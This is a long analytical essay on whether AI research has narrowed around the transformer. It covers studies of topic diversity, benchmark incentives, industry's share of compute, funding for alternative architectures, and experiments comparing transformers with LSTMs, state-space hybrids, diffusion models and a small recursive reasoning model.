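Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020. They identified the AI papers by category and vocabulary. A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same abstracts, produced 557 usable topics, such as medical scans, online advertising and Gaussian processes.

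They then measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers spread over the topics. Weitzman diversity adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling index takes account of both:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose a field has only two topics, 0.8 apart. If papers divide evenly between them, D is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If 90% of papers are on one topic, D falls to 0.144, but Weitzman diversity stays the same because the small topic still exists.

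The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, as measured by balance and the Rao-Stirling index. Weitzman diversity, a third measure, mostly levelled off earlier. Some robustness tests showed a decline in the final years, but the main result, that the field stopped getting broader, is milder than the paper's title suggests. The field was also growing very quickly, with 60% of all its papers dating from after 2018, so a topic that kept its share was still gaining papers.

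The larger problem is that these topics are mostly areas of study, such as medical scans or translation, rather than types of model. The index might hardly change if everyone in those two areas switched to the transformer. The data also end two months before Google's vision transformer paper, so they do not cover most of the transformer's spread beyond language.

Klinger and colleagues also found that companies do narrower research than other organisations. They drew repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, and the samples involving companies were less diverse on every measure. The gap is less clear when they compare individual organisations and adjust for how much each one publishes. Companies were narrower in 15 of the 18 versions of that calculation, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were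 among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, so being at the centre of the field may matter as much as being a company.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, have much newer data, covering 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. They describe each paper by how often it uses each word, and measure how far apart two papers are with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

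d(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)),  where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

P and Q are the two papers' word frequencies, and M is their average. The distance is 0 for papers with identical frequencies and 1 for papers with no words in common. If each paper used only two words, equally often, and the papers shared one of them, the distance would be about 0.71. Real papers are usually much closer to 1.

For each year, Bekkerman and colleagues took 10,000 random pairs and averaged their distances. The average barely changed in mathematics and physics, but in computer science it fell almost in a straight line from 2015. If anything, it fell slightly more slowly after 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI writing tools can't have started the trend. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to computer scientists' own habits, as more of them work on deep learning and generative AI.

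That is probably right, but AI research itself may not have become more uniform. Suppose two AI papers are on average 0.90 apart and every other pair of computer science papers is 0.95 apart. If AI grows from 30% to 60% of computer science, the overall average falls from about 0.946 to 0.932, even though AI papers are no more alike than before. Formatting may also explain some of the fall. In the health and life sciences, most of the decline disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about licences, author contributions and the like. The team didn't apply this filter to computer science, where the share of papers following one standard seven-section order rose from 1% to 19%.

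### How far language models have spread

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) counted the papers related to large language models among 168,331 papers at 77 computer science conferences in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*. They found 503 in 2019 and 7,109 in 2024. By 2024 these papers made up more than 60% of papers at conferences on language, around 20% at general machine learning conferences and around 10% at conferences on computer vision. Very few appeared at conferences on theory.

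An AI model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and the category is broad. It can include a paper on using a chatbot to control a robot, whose authors may have no interest in architecture, as well as a paper that proposes replacing the transformer in a language model. The count therefore shows that language models have become a common subject, but not how many researchers are committed to the transformer. The topics at machine learning conferences are more informative. Xia and colleagues found a strong emphasis there on making transformers more efficient, for instance by removing weights or storing them with fewer digits. This is exploitation in the sense used in the models, since each improvement makes the existing design harder to beat.

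*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025 into 324 topics. By 2025, reasoning, long texts and training models on human preferences each had more than 200 papers a year, while work on machine translation was flat or falling. The paper describes a general move from optimising architectures towards building systems that combine perception, reasoning and interaction. If so, the search for a successor may be losing people to work on what transformers can do, even if nobody thinks the transformer is the best possible design.

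The raw counts don't measure growth well because the collection is uneven. It has only 264 papers from the core machine learning conferences in 2020 and 4,703 from 2021, and its 2025 data is incomplete. Xue and colleagues had a language model extract the architecture from the full text of each paper, and they have put the database online. Somebody could use it to estimate how many papers a year propose an alternative to the transformer. That estimate would be much more useful for this question than another index of topics, although it would still miss work that companies keep secret.

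Language researchers are also moving their papers to general machine learning venues. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP). On average, the share of their papers at these venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Among newcomers, 5% of those who started in 2019 published most of their first three papers there, compared with 21% of those who started in 2024.

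Researchers have good reason to submit language papers to general venues. Jurgens matched papers at these venues with the most similar papers at language conferences and found that the ones at general venues received about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the difference was about 118%. He doesn't claim that the venue causes the difference, and it may not, because two papers on the same subject can differ a lot in quality and researchers may send their best work to the general venues.

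This migration could narrow research further, or it could help a new architecture spread. A language researcher who writes for the same reviewers as everyone else has less reason to develop a method that suits only language. But a new architecture presented at one of these conferences immediately reaches people in every branch of the field, so they could adopt it faster.

### Do benchmarks protect the dominant method?

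In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson blame the narrowing on how AI researchers judge one another's work. Until the late 1980s, government funders gave AI researchers large grants and little supervision, and the researchers split into camps that couldn't agree on what counted as progress. After the results disappointed them, American funders began to demand measurable improvement on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test examples used to score systems. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a senior language researcher dates part of this change to 2001, when Anthony Tether became director of DARPA, as ARPA is now called. The researcher recalled that earlier DARPA grants had paid for crazy ideas that might turn into breakthroughs, whereas Tether wanted metrics.

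According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarks made the field more productive because newcomers could see at once what to work on and whether their work had succeeded. But a benchmark usually rewards accuracy alone, so a method gets no credit for being easier to understand or using less electricity. Large deep learning models are unusually accurate, and they improve fairly dependably with more data and compute, so scaling a proven method is a safe way to get a result. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning models are so opaque that other researchers struggle to judge them except by benchmarks, which makes the field rely on benchmarks even more.

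Researchers have more incentive to adjust the leading method than to develop a challenger, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 80. A small change to the leading method is expected to score about 80, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it has about an even chance of setting a record. The first version of a challenger is expected to score 74, with a standard deviation of 3. To set a record, it has to score two standard deviations above that, which has about a 2% chance of happening. The challenger might reach 90 after five years of work, but the researcher has to publish something in the meantime.

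The history of AI provides an equally strong argument on the other side. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls the deep learning revolution a triumph for benchmarking. AlexNet is the best example, because its result in a public contest with a hidden test set convinced researchers whom three people from Toronto could hardly have persuaded by argument alone. Neural translation convinced sceptics in much the same way at WMT 2016. Koch and Peterson themselves say that benchmarking brought statistical machine learning into a field that symbolic AI had dominated.

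Both arguments can be right, because a new method gets no credit from a benchmark until it beats the existing ones, and then it gets a lot. This would produce long periods of neglect followed by sudden changes, as happened with diffusion models. Benchmarks mainly harm good ideas by delaying their recognition, though it's hard to say how many are never recognized.

The choice of benchmark also matters a lot. Good scores on MNIST did little for neural networks, but ImageNet was large enough to show their advantage. Xue and colleagues found that papers presenting benchmarks or datasets rose from 10% of the total in 2022 to 18% in 2025, and that nearly all the most common subjects were connected with language models. New tests of this kind will make it easier to show that a challenger does the transformer's job better. They won't help much if the challenger's strength is something today's models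 hardly do, such as learning continuously while in use. Somebody would first have to build a respected test for that.

Competing on benchmarks has also become more expensive since AlexNet, which was trained on two graphics cards. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on compute to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. A small group may be unable to afford the compute for a winning score, even if its architecture is good enough to get one.

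Koch and Peterson describe a monoculture of deep learning, a much broader category than the transformer. The transformer replaced the LSTM within this monoculture, under the benchmark system. Their argument therefore gives more reason to worry about a new learning method's chances than about those of a new architecture that trains in the usual way and can score well early.

### Industry's share

Companies' incentives matter more than they used to. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that almost 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies, working alone or with universities, built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

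Newer figures look similar. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked in 2025, up from 40% in 2019.

Xia and colleagues ranked organisations by the number of language-model papers they published, and Google came first or second every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, universities such as Tsinghua and Zhejiang in China and Nanyang in Singapore had become leading publishers. Xia and colleagues see this as a sign that universities' research capacity is growing, helped by models that anyone can download. Another likely reason is that companies now publish less of what they find. If so, counts of papers increasingly reflect academic research and are a poor guide to what the best-equipped laboratories are trying.

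Universities write most AI papers, but companies own most of the computing hardware used for AI. Paper counts could therefore miss a serious search for the transformer's successor inside a large company. They could also exaggerate the effort going into alternatives if academics publish many new architectures that nobody trains at a useful size.

A company with a leading transformer also has mixed incentives. It would gain more than anyone from a cheaper architecture because it spends the most on compute. But it has customers to serve and specialised software to maintain, and a researcher who uses a thousand chips to test a speculative idea takes them from a project with a release date. Hybrids such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next suggest that large companies will adopt new components when the savings are clear, which is less risky than replacing the whole design.

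### Llion Jones on money and pressure

In the October 2025 talk reported by VentureBeat, Llion Jones said that AI has never had so much interest, funding and talent, and that this has somehow narrowed the research. Besides the pressure from investors, he described academics who keep checking whether a rival has published their idea first, and who rush out their papers as a result. He thinks high salaries don't free people from this pressure, because a star newly hired on enormous pay feels obliged to prove their worth quickly and goes for easy wins.

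His point about scooping seems to conflict with the argument for the priority rule, in which the fear of coming second should drive people out of crowded areas. But that fear also discourages slow work, and a quiet area can be the riskier choice if work there takes much longer. Suppose a researcher in a crowded area has a 5% chance each month of being scooped and needs three months to finish. The chance of finishing first is about 86% (0.95³). In a quiet area the monthly risk might be only 1%, but a new architecture could take three years, so the chance falls to about 70% (0.99³⁶).

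Jones contrasted this with Sakana AI, where he said an employee got a week to try an unusual idea that would have met with scepticism elsewhere. The idea became the continuous thought machine, a network whose units settle on an answer over a series of internal steps, and a leading conference accepted the paper. This is a single success chosen by Jones, who runs the research, and he didn't say in the talk how often such weeks produced nothing.

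As Sakana's co-founder, he also stands to gain if people believe him, and the company announced a new funding round the following month. Still, he worked at Google for years before and after the transformer, so he knows the pressures he describes. The publication studies fit his account of a crowded field reasonably well, but they can't show whether investors caused the crowding. Computer science papers were already becoming more similar in 2015, long before the current investment boom.

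### Money for other designs

Investors are also funding companies that are moving away from the dominant approach. The table gives the announced amounts for seven of them, two of which raised money in late 2024.

| Company | What it is working on | Amount raised | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | A brain-inspired architecture to replace the transformer | $10 million | Late 2024 |
| Liquid AI | Compact models that use little or no attention | $250 million | December 2024 |
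| Sakana AI | Nature-inspired methods, and AI for Japan | About $135 million | November 2025 |
| Inception | Language models based on diffusion | $50 million | November 2025 |
| Unconventional AI | A new kind of energy-efficient computer for AI | $475 million | December 2025 |
| Flapping Airplanes | Models that learn from far less data | $180 million | January 2026 |
| AMI Labs | Models that learn how the physical world behaves | $1.03 billion | March 2026 |

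Some of the founders have changed the direction of their fields before. Stefano Ermon, who worked on diffusion for images when few others did, co-founded Inception to apply it to text. Yann LeCun, who kept working on neural networks while they were unpopular, started AMI Labs after leaving Meta. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, invested in Pathway.

The seven rounds total about $2.1 billion, more than 200 times what CIFAR reportedly gave the neural network group over ten years. So unconventional AI research can now raise money, at least for people with strong reputations. The sum is still small next to spending on transformers. OpenAI alone announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025. That money also pays for serving customers, so research spending is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development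 in 2024. That is more than twice the total of the seven rounds, which also have to cover salaries and probably have to last several years.

Much of the $2.1 billion isn't for replacing the transformer. LeCun's published models predict an abstract description of what comes next in a video, instead of the next word, but they use vision transformers. Diffusion models for text generally contain a transformer too. Unconventional AI is designing hardware, and some of Sakana's best-known work runs on ordinary language models. Only Liquid AI and Pathway, with $260 million between them, are clearly built around a different architecture, and Liquid AI has released hybrids that keep some attention.

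The total also wrongly suggests a single community. Nearly half the money went to one company, and the seven companies are pursuing quite different ideas and share little software or know-how, so most of these approaches may still be below critical mass. Large funding rounds can change this by letting a founder hire a whole group at once.

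## Experiments comparing the transformer with its challengers

A small group with a promising new architecture still has to prove that the design beats the transformer. A few people with one rented machine can do that if it already wins in small models, but not if it wins only in models that cost millions of dollars to train.

Showing that the transformer worked took little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute for every model in the 2017 paper and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, could do that in about three and a half hours at 40% of their top speed. Barnett also catalogued 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models, and found that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. But the estimates leave out failed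 experiments and much of the later testing at larger scale. The compute used to develop each new innovation, excluding those that need almost none, has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median for 2028 would be 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25,000 times the transformer's total.

### How large the transformer's lead was

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs and transformers trained on the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. It measured their loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. The two designs did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but the LSTMs' loss levelled off within the first hundred tokens or so, while the transformers' loss kept falling to the end. The size of the transformer's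 lead therefore depends on how much preceding text the test provides.

Ho and colleagues used statistics to convert the transformer's lead into a compute-equivalent gain. They took 103 transformers and 127 other language models, most of them recurrent, and fitted a formula that predicts loss from a model's size, training data and publication date. The formula included a factor that applied only to transformers, and the best fit put their loss 4.6% lower than that of other models with the same size and data.

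A difference of 4.6% sounds trivial, but loss falls very slowly as compute rises. If loss is proportional to C^(−α), reducing it by 4.6% is worth as much as multiplying compute by

(1/0.954)^(1/α)

Ho and colleagues' gain of 7.2 corresponds to an α of about 0.024, at which ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 5%. If α were 0.05, the same 4.6% reduction in loss would correspond to a gain of only 2.6. Small errors in the fitted curve therefore cause large errors in the gain, which is one reason the gain's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

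Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million weights, subtracted 1.9 from every loss because no model can predict text perfectly, and fitted a curve to each family. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so the gap grows with compute. The table shows how much the size of the gap depends on where it is measured. It also includes a figure that Ho and colleagues cite from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who compared the 2017 transformer with an LSTM translation system from 2014.

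| Comparison | How many times more compute the older design needs |
|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, English-to-French translation | 61 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistics on 230 language models | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted loss of 3.4 | 7.9 |
| The same experiments, adjusted loss of 2.5 | 29 |
| The same experiments, compute budgets of 2017 | about 77 |
| The same experiments, extrapolated to budgets of 2023 | 352 |

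The translation figure probably overstates the transformer's advantage, since it also includes three years of other improvements. Ho and colleagues' main formula probably understates it for large models. The formula applies the same percentage advantage at every scale, so it averages over small models, where the lead was modest, and large ones, where it may have been enormous.

The figure of 352 is the least certain because it extrapolates to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, tens of thousands of times more than Gundlach and colleagues used in their largest run. To test how sensitive such extrapolations are, they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. Their estimate of all progress between 2012 and 2023, originally 3,360-fold, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

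Two features of the experiments could also bias the result in opposite directions. The passages were only 128 tokens long, which hides much of the advantage that Kaplan and colleagues found for transformers on later tokens. But researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips from 2017. A university group could afford that, so it could also discover that a challenger's scaling curve is steeper than the transformer's, but it couldn't check that the curve stays steep at larger scales. It would have to persuade somebody with much more compute to believe an extrapolation, which would be hard if the challenger started out behind the transformer, as scale-dependent methods may.

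### Why estimates of progress disagree

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms improved training efficiency about 22,000-fold in roughly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold improvement, which is the product of three factors. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold improvement, and the gain from switching grew as training budgets rose.

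Some other improvements, like the transformer, help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that this is true of the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most. The model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that many past improvements in pretraining were worth more at higher compute.

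Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, agrees that the transformer was a huge step and guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm have added perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. He thinks other estimates look higher because they also count gains such as better training data and software written for particular chips. His example is nanochat, a small model that Andrej Karpathy trained for $73 to match GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for better data.

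Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and he chose rather than measured these four numbers, to show that his account could fit the total. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that he should also count training methods applied after pretraining, such as learning from human feedback, because they let a small model match a larger one that lacks them.

Some estimates are far higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The estimate includes training after pretraining. A commenter on the forum version of the post objected that the result depends mostly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for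 inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with a small fraction of the compute. If the objection is right, the estimate reflects the inefficiency of those models more than new discoveries.

A challenger's chances depend largely on how many of these gains it can share. Better data should help almost any architecture, but software written to make attention run fast won't help a design that doesn't use attention.

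### Improvements that disappear when someone else tries them

Rivals usually want to see an idea work in their own code before they adopt it, and most modifications of the transformer fail this test. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one Google codebase. They held the training settings constant, kept either the model's size or its computation about the same where they could, and tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

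Most changes to the transformer brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were either small, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower. Several others had been developed in the codebase used for the experiments. To check their implementations, Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques. Six replied, and all confirmed that the new version was correct.

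Holding the settings constant stops researchers from tuning their favourite design until it wins, but the settings already suited the transformer. A design that needs a different learning rate will look worse than it is. The study therefore gives good evidence that most modifications aren't easy replacements, but weaker evidence that they have nothing to offer.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer modifications and a model of 1.2 billion weights. They trained the unmodified transformer with three different random seeds to measure how much its average score on 12 tests varied by chance. Six modifications scored clearly above that range, six clearly below it, and seven within it. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 19 comparisons should look significant by chance,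 so the team applied a stricter threshold. Only two improvements passed, and one of them broke down in training with all three seeds at 3 billion weights.

Softpick, the only method to pass the strict test, lets attention give irrelevant words a weight of exactly zero. It raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. The improvement is still uncertain, because the test uses only three runs to estimate how much scores vary by chance. Directly comparing three Softpick runs with three ordinary ones gives a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 after multiplying by the 19 comparisons, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

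For some changes, loss was a poor guide to test scores. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 percentage points. A group that reported only loss could have presented the two functions as nearly equal.

These tests are still affordable. Each smaller run took 16 hours on eight chips, or about $400 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, and each 3-billion-weight run cost about $3,500. A small group can therefore repeat runs, test on real tasks and try more than one size, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. Doing so would at least show whether the gain was luck.

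Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested larger models in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion weights and found that the best one changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, which was designed by an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer in the smallest version, 2.45 against 2.47. In the largest version its loss was higher, 1.55 against 1.49, although it used more computation. The ordinary transformer was often not the best at a given size, but it improved fastest as models grew.

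Performer, an early challenger, did particularly badly. It used linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Between two of the sizes, Performer's loss fell by 2.7% while the transformer's fell by 8.4%. That result made linear attention look like a dead end in 2022, and it may have been one for designs of Performer's generation.

### A memory that doesn't grow

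Newer versions of the idea are now the transformer's most serious challengers. Ordinary attention keeps the key and value of every earlier token and compares each new query with all of them. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, and this allows some useful algebra. The output for token t becomes

(q_t·k₁)v₁ + (q_t·k₂)v₂ + … + (q_t·k_t)v_t = S_t q_t

where S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ. The network no longer needs the old keys and values, because the grid of numbers S already contains their sum. For each new token it adds one product to S and multiplies S by the query.

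With keys and values of length 128, S has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token, so after 100,000 tokens it holds 25.6 million, about 1,560 times as many. This is why developers who want to sell AI agents and models that handle long documents and conversations care about these designs.

State-space models use a similar update:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

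Here x_t is the input, y_t the output and h_t the memory. A_t controls how much of the old memory survives, much like the gates of an LSTM. The difference is that in an LSTM the gates depend on the previous memory, so each step has to wait for the last one. In Mamba, the best-known state-space model, A_t depends only on the current input, and the steps combine in advance:

h₂ = A₂A₁h₀ + A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

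A chip can compute many such combinations at once and then join them, so Mamba trains in parallel like a transformer. When it runs, it uses a fixed amount of memory, like an LSTM.

A fixed-size memory, however, can't hold everything. When the network looks up the value stored under key k_j, linear attention returns v_j plus a bit of every other value, in proportion to how much that value's key overlaps with k_j. The values don't interfere if all the keys are at right angles to one another, but at most 128 128-dimensional keys can be. Newer designs such as DeltaNet reduce the interference without enlarging the memory. They erase what is stored under a key before writing something new, and gated versions also let old material fade.

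A model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy every text exactly beyond some length. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, and there are D^L texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so the memory needs at least L log₂ D bits to reproduce every one perfectly. Samy Jelassi and three colleagues published this argument in 2024 and tested it by giving trained models a phone book and asking for one person's number. With about 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

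This weakness also affects predictions on ordinary text, because writers reuse names and phrases. A Stanford-led group that included Simran Arora examined why gated convolutions, the family that includes Hyena, had a higher loss than attention. It traced 82% of the gap to tokens that a model could have predicted by recalling earlier text in the passage.

### What the matched comparisons found

Mamba is a good test of how far a small team can get. Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton released it in December 2023, with models of up to 2.8 billion weights. The largest matched transformers about twice its size on common language tests. These small-scale results attracted a great deal of attention and made other researchers take a state-space model seriously.

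The next comparison took the resources of a large company. In 2024 a group at Nvidia trained an 8-billion-weight transformer and Mamba-type models of the same size on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. One run of that length takes about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 4,000 times the total for all the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tests but did worse when they had to copy from the text or learn from examples in the question. The group's hybrid model, which used attention in only 4 of its 56 layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, and the group predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast.

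Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made one of the most careful comparisons in October 2025 with Kimi Linear, a hybrid model that has 48 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token. The hybrid did better than a full-attention version trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. In separate scaling experiments, Moonshot put the hybrid's advantage in training compute at a factor of 1.16, which is far smaller than any estimate of the transformer's lead over the LSTM, including the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval. The savings are much larger when the model is in use, because three quarters of its attention layers no longer keep a memory that grows with the text. The model needs up to 75% less of this memory, and Moonshot reported up to six times the speed with a million tokens of input.

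Other groups report larger training gains. The Allen Institute for AI said in March 2026 that its 7-billion-weight Olmo Hybrid matched its predecessor's score on a test of general knowledge with about half as many training tokens. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM without any attention compares well with transformers at up to 7 billion weights, especially on long inputs. But in both cases the architecture's developers ran the tests, and matching one benchmark score with half the tokens doesn't necessarily make training twice as efficient overall. Even a twofold gain would fall short of a transformer-quality breakthrough.

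### Hybrids in 2026

Companies have already adopted hybrids. The table lists some openly released models and the number of fixed-memory layers (state-space or linear-attention) each has per full-attention layer.

| Model | Developer | Released | Fixed-memory layers per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba | AI21 Labs | March 2024 | 7 |
| MiniMax-01 | MiniMax | January 2025 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | September 2025 | 3 |
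| Granite 4.0 | IBM | October 2025 | 9 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | October 2025 | 3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | about 4 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | 3 |
| Olmo Hybrid | Allen Institute for AI | March 2026 | 3 |

There is no agreed best ratio, and the right one probably depends on whether the developer cares more about cost or accuracy. But all these developers kept some attention layers. Even a few let a model look up an exact name or number, which is what the fixed memory does worst, while the other layers do most of the processing with less computation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those are hybrids too.

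After building two very large hybrids, MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer with MiniMax-M2, released in October 2025. Its engineers explained that in small experiments the hybrid had looked just as good on the standard tests. At larger scale it was worse at reasoning that required several connected steps, which those tests didn't detect. They also found that the software for linear attention was immature. It was more sensitive to rounding errors and didn't work well with common tricks for reusing earlier computation.

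Gundlach and colleagues worry that good ideas can look mediocre in small models. MiniMax had the opposite problem, since its hybrid looked good in small models but turned out to be mediocre at larger scale. A small group can't rule out either error with small experiments. But Alibaba kept the three-to-one ratio when it moved from Qwen3-Next to the much larger Qwen3.5, so MiniMax's trouble may have come from its particular kind of linear attention or its higher ratio rather than from hybrids in general.

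Meanwhile, the transformer is becoming more efficient on long inputs. DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, uses a small, fast scorer to pick 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one and applies full attention only to those. The scorer still processes every earlier token, but uses much less compute on each than full attention would. Improvements like this weaken the case for switching to a challenger.

### Filling in the blanks

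Diffusion language models mostly change how a transformer generates text. In the most common version, training hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the network learns to fill them in. To generate an answer, the model starts with every token blank, predicts them all, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and predicts the rest again. If it fills in 200 tokens over 20 rounds, it needs 20 passes through the network, whereas an ordinary model, which generates one token at a time, needs 200.

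The start-up Inception reported in 2025 that its Mercury Coder generated more than 1,000 tokens a second on a single H100. But Shen Nie and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a diffusion model of this type needs about 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. That would be a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.06, though the comparison isn't exact because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on a diffusion model's loss. The same group later trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, which was competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size on many tests.

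Researchers at Carnegie Mellon reported in 2025 that diffusion overtakes ordinary training when text is limited and compute is plentiful. An ordinary model soon stops improving from repeated training on the same text, while a diffusion model keeps benefiting for longer because it has to predict different missing words on each pass. This might matter a lot in a few years, since compute has been growing faster than the supply of good text. So far, most developers have been able to avoid running short of text.

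### One author and seven million weights

One person can still demonstrate a lot. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published the Tiny Recursive Model alone in October 2025. It has about 7 million weights, compared with 671 billion in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Large language models had done surprisingly badly on these puzzles, especially the second version, ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025.

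The model keeps the puzzle x, its current answer y and a scratchpad z, and repeatedly applies the same small network f:

z ← f(x, y, z), six times
y ← f(y, z), once

The model runs this cycle three times per round, for up to 16 rounds. The network has only two layers, but each round applies them 21 times, so one round amounts to 42 layers and 16 rounds to 672. During training the model receives a correction after each round, so it learns to improve a flawed answer. To make up for the small number of puzzles, Jolicoeur-Martineau created about a thousand variants of each by recolouring, rotating and flipping the grids. Training took about three days on four H100s.

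| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Her paper reports these scores. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested the model on puzzles that aren't public and got slightly lower scores, 40% and 6.2%. The result held up reasonably well, and one researcher with four chips had trained a model that beat several of the world's best-funded models on a respected test.

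The comparison is uneven because the language models could also write code and answer questions about history, while the Tiny Recursive Model can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on and must be trained separately for Sudoku and for mazes. Its version for ARC-AGI also uses ordinary attention in its two layers. Its results are stronger evidence against the idea that hard reasoning requires a huge model than against the transformer itself.

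It's also unclear whether the method would benefit from scale. On Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made the model worse, probably because it began to memorise its small training set. More data might solve that, but someone would have to fund the experiment. Other researchers picked up the idea quickly. A team from Nvidia won the 2025 ARC Prize contest with about 24% on ARC-AGI-2, using a system that combined a language model with a version of the recursive model.

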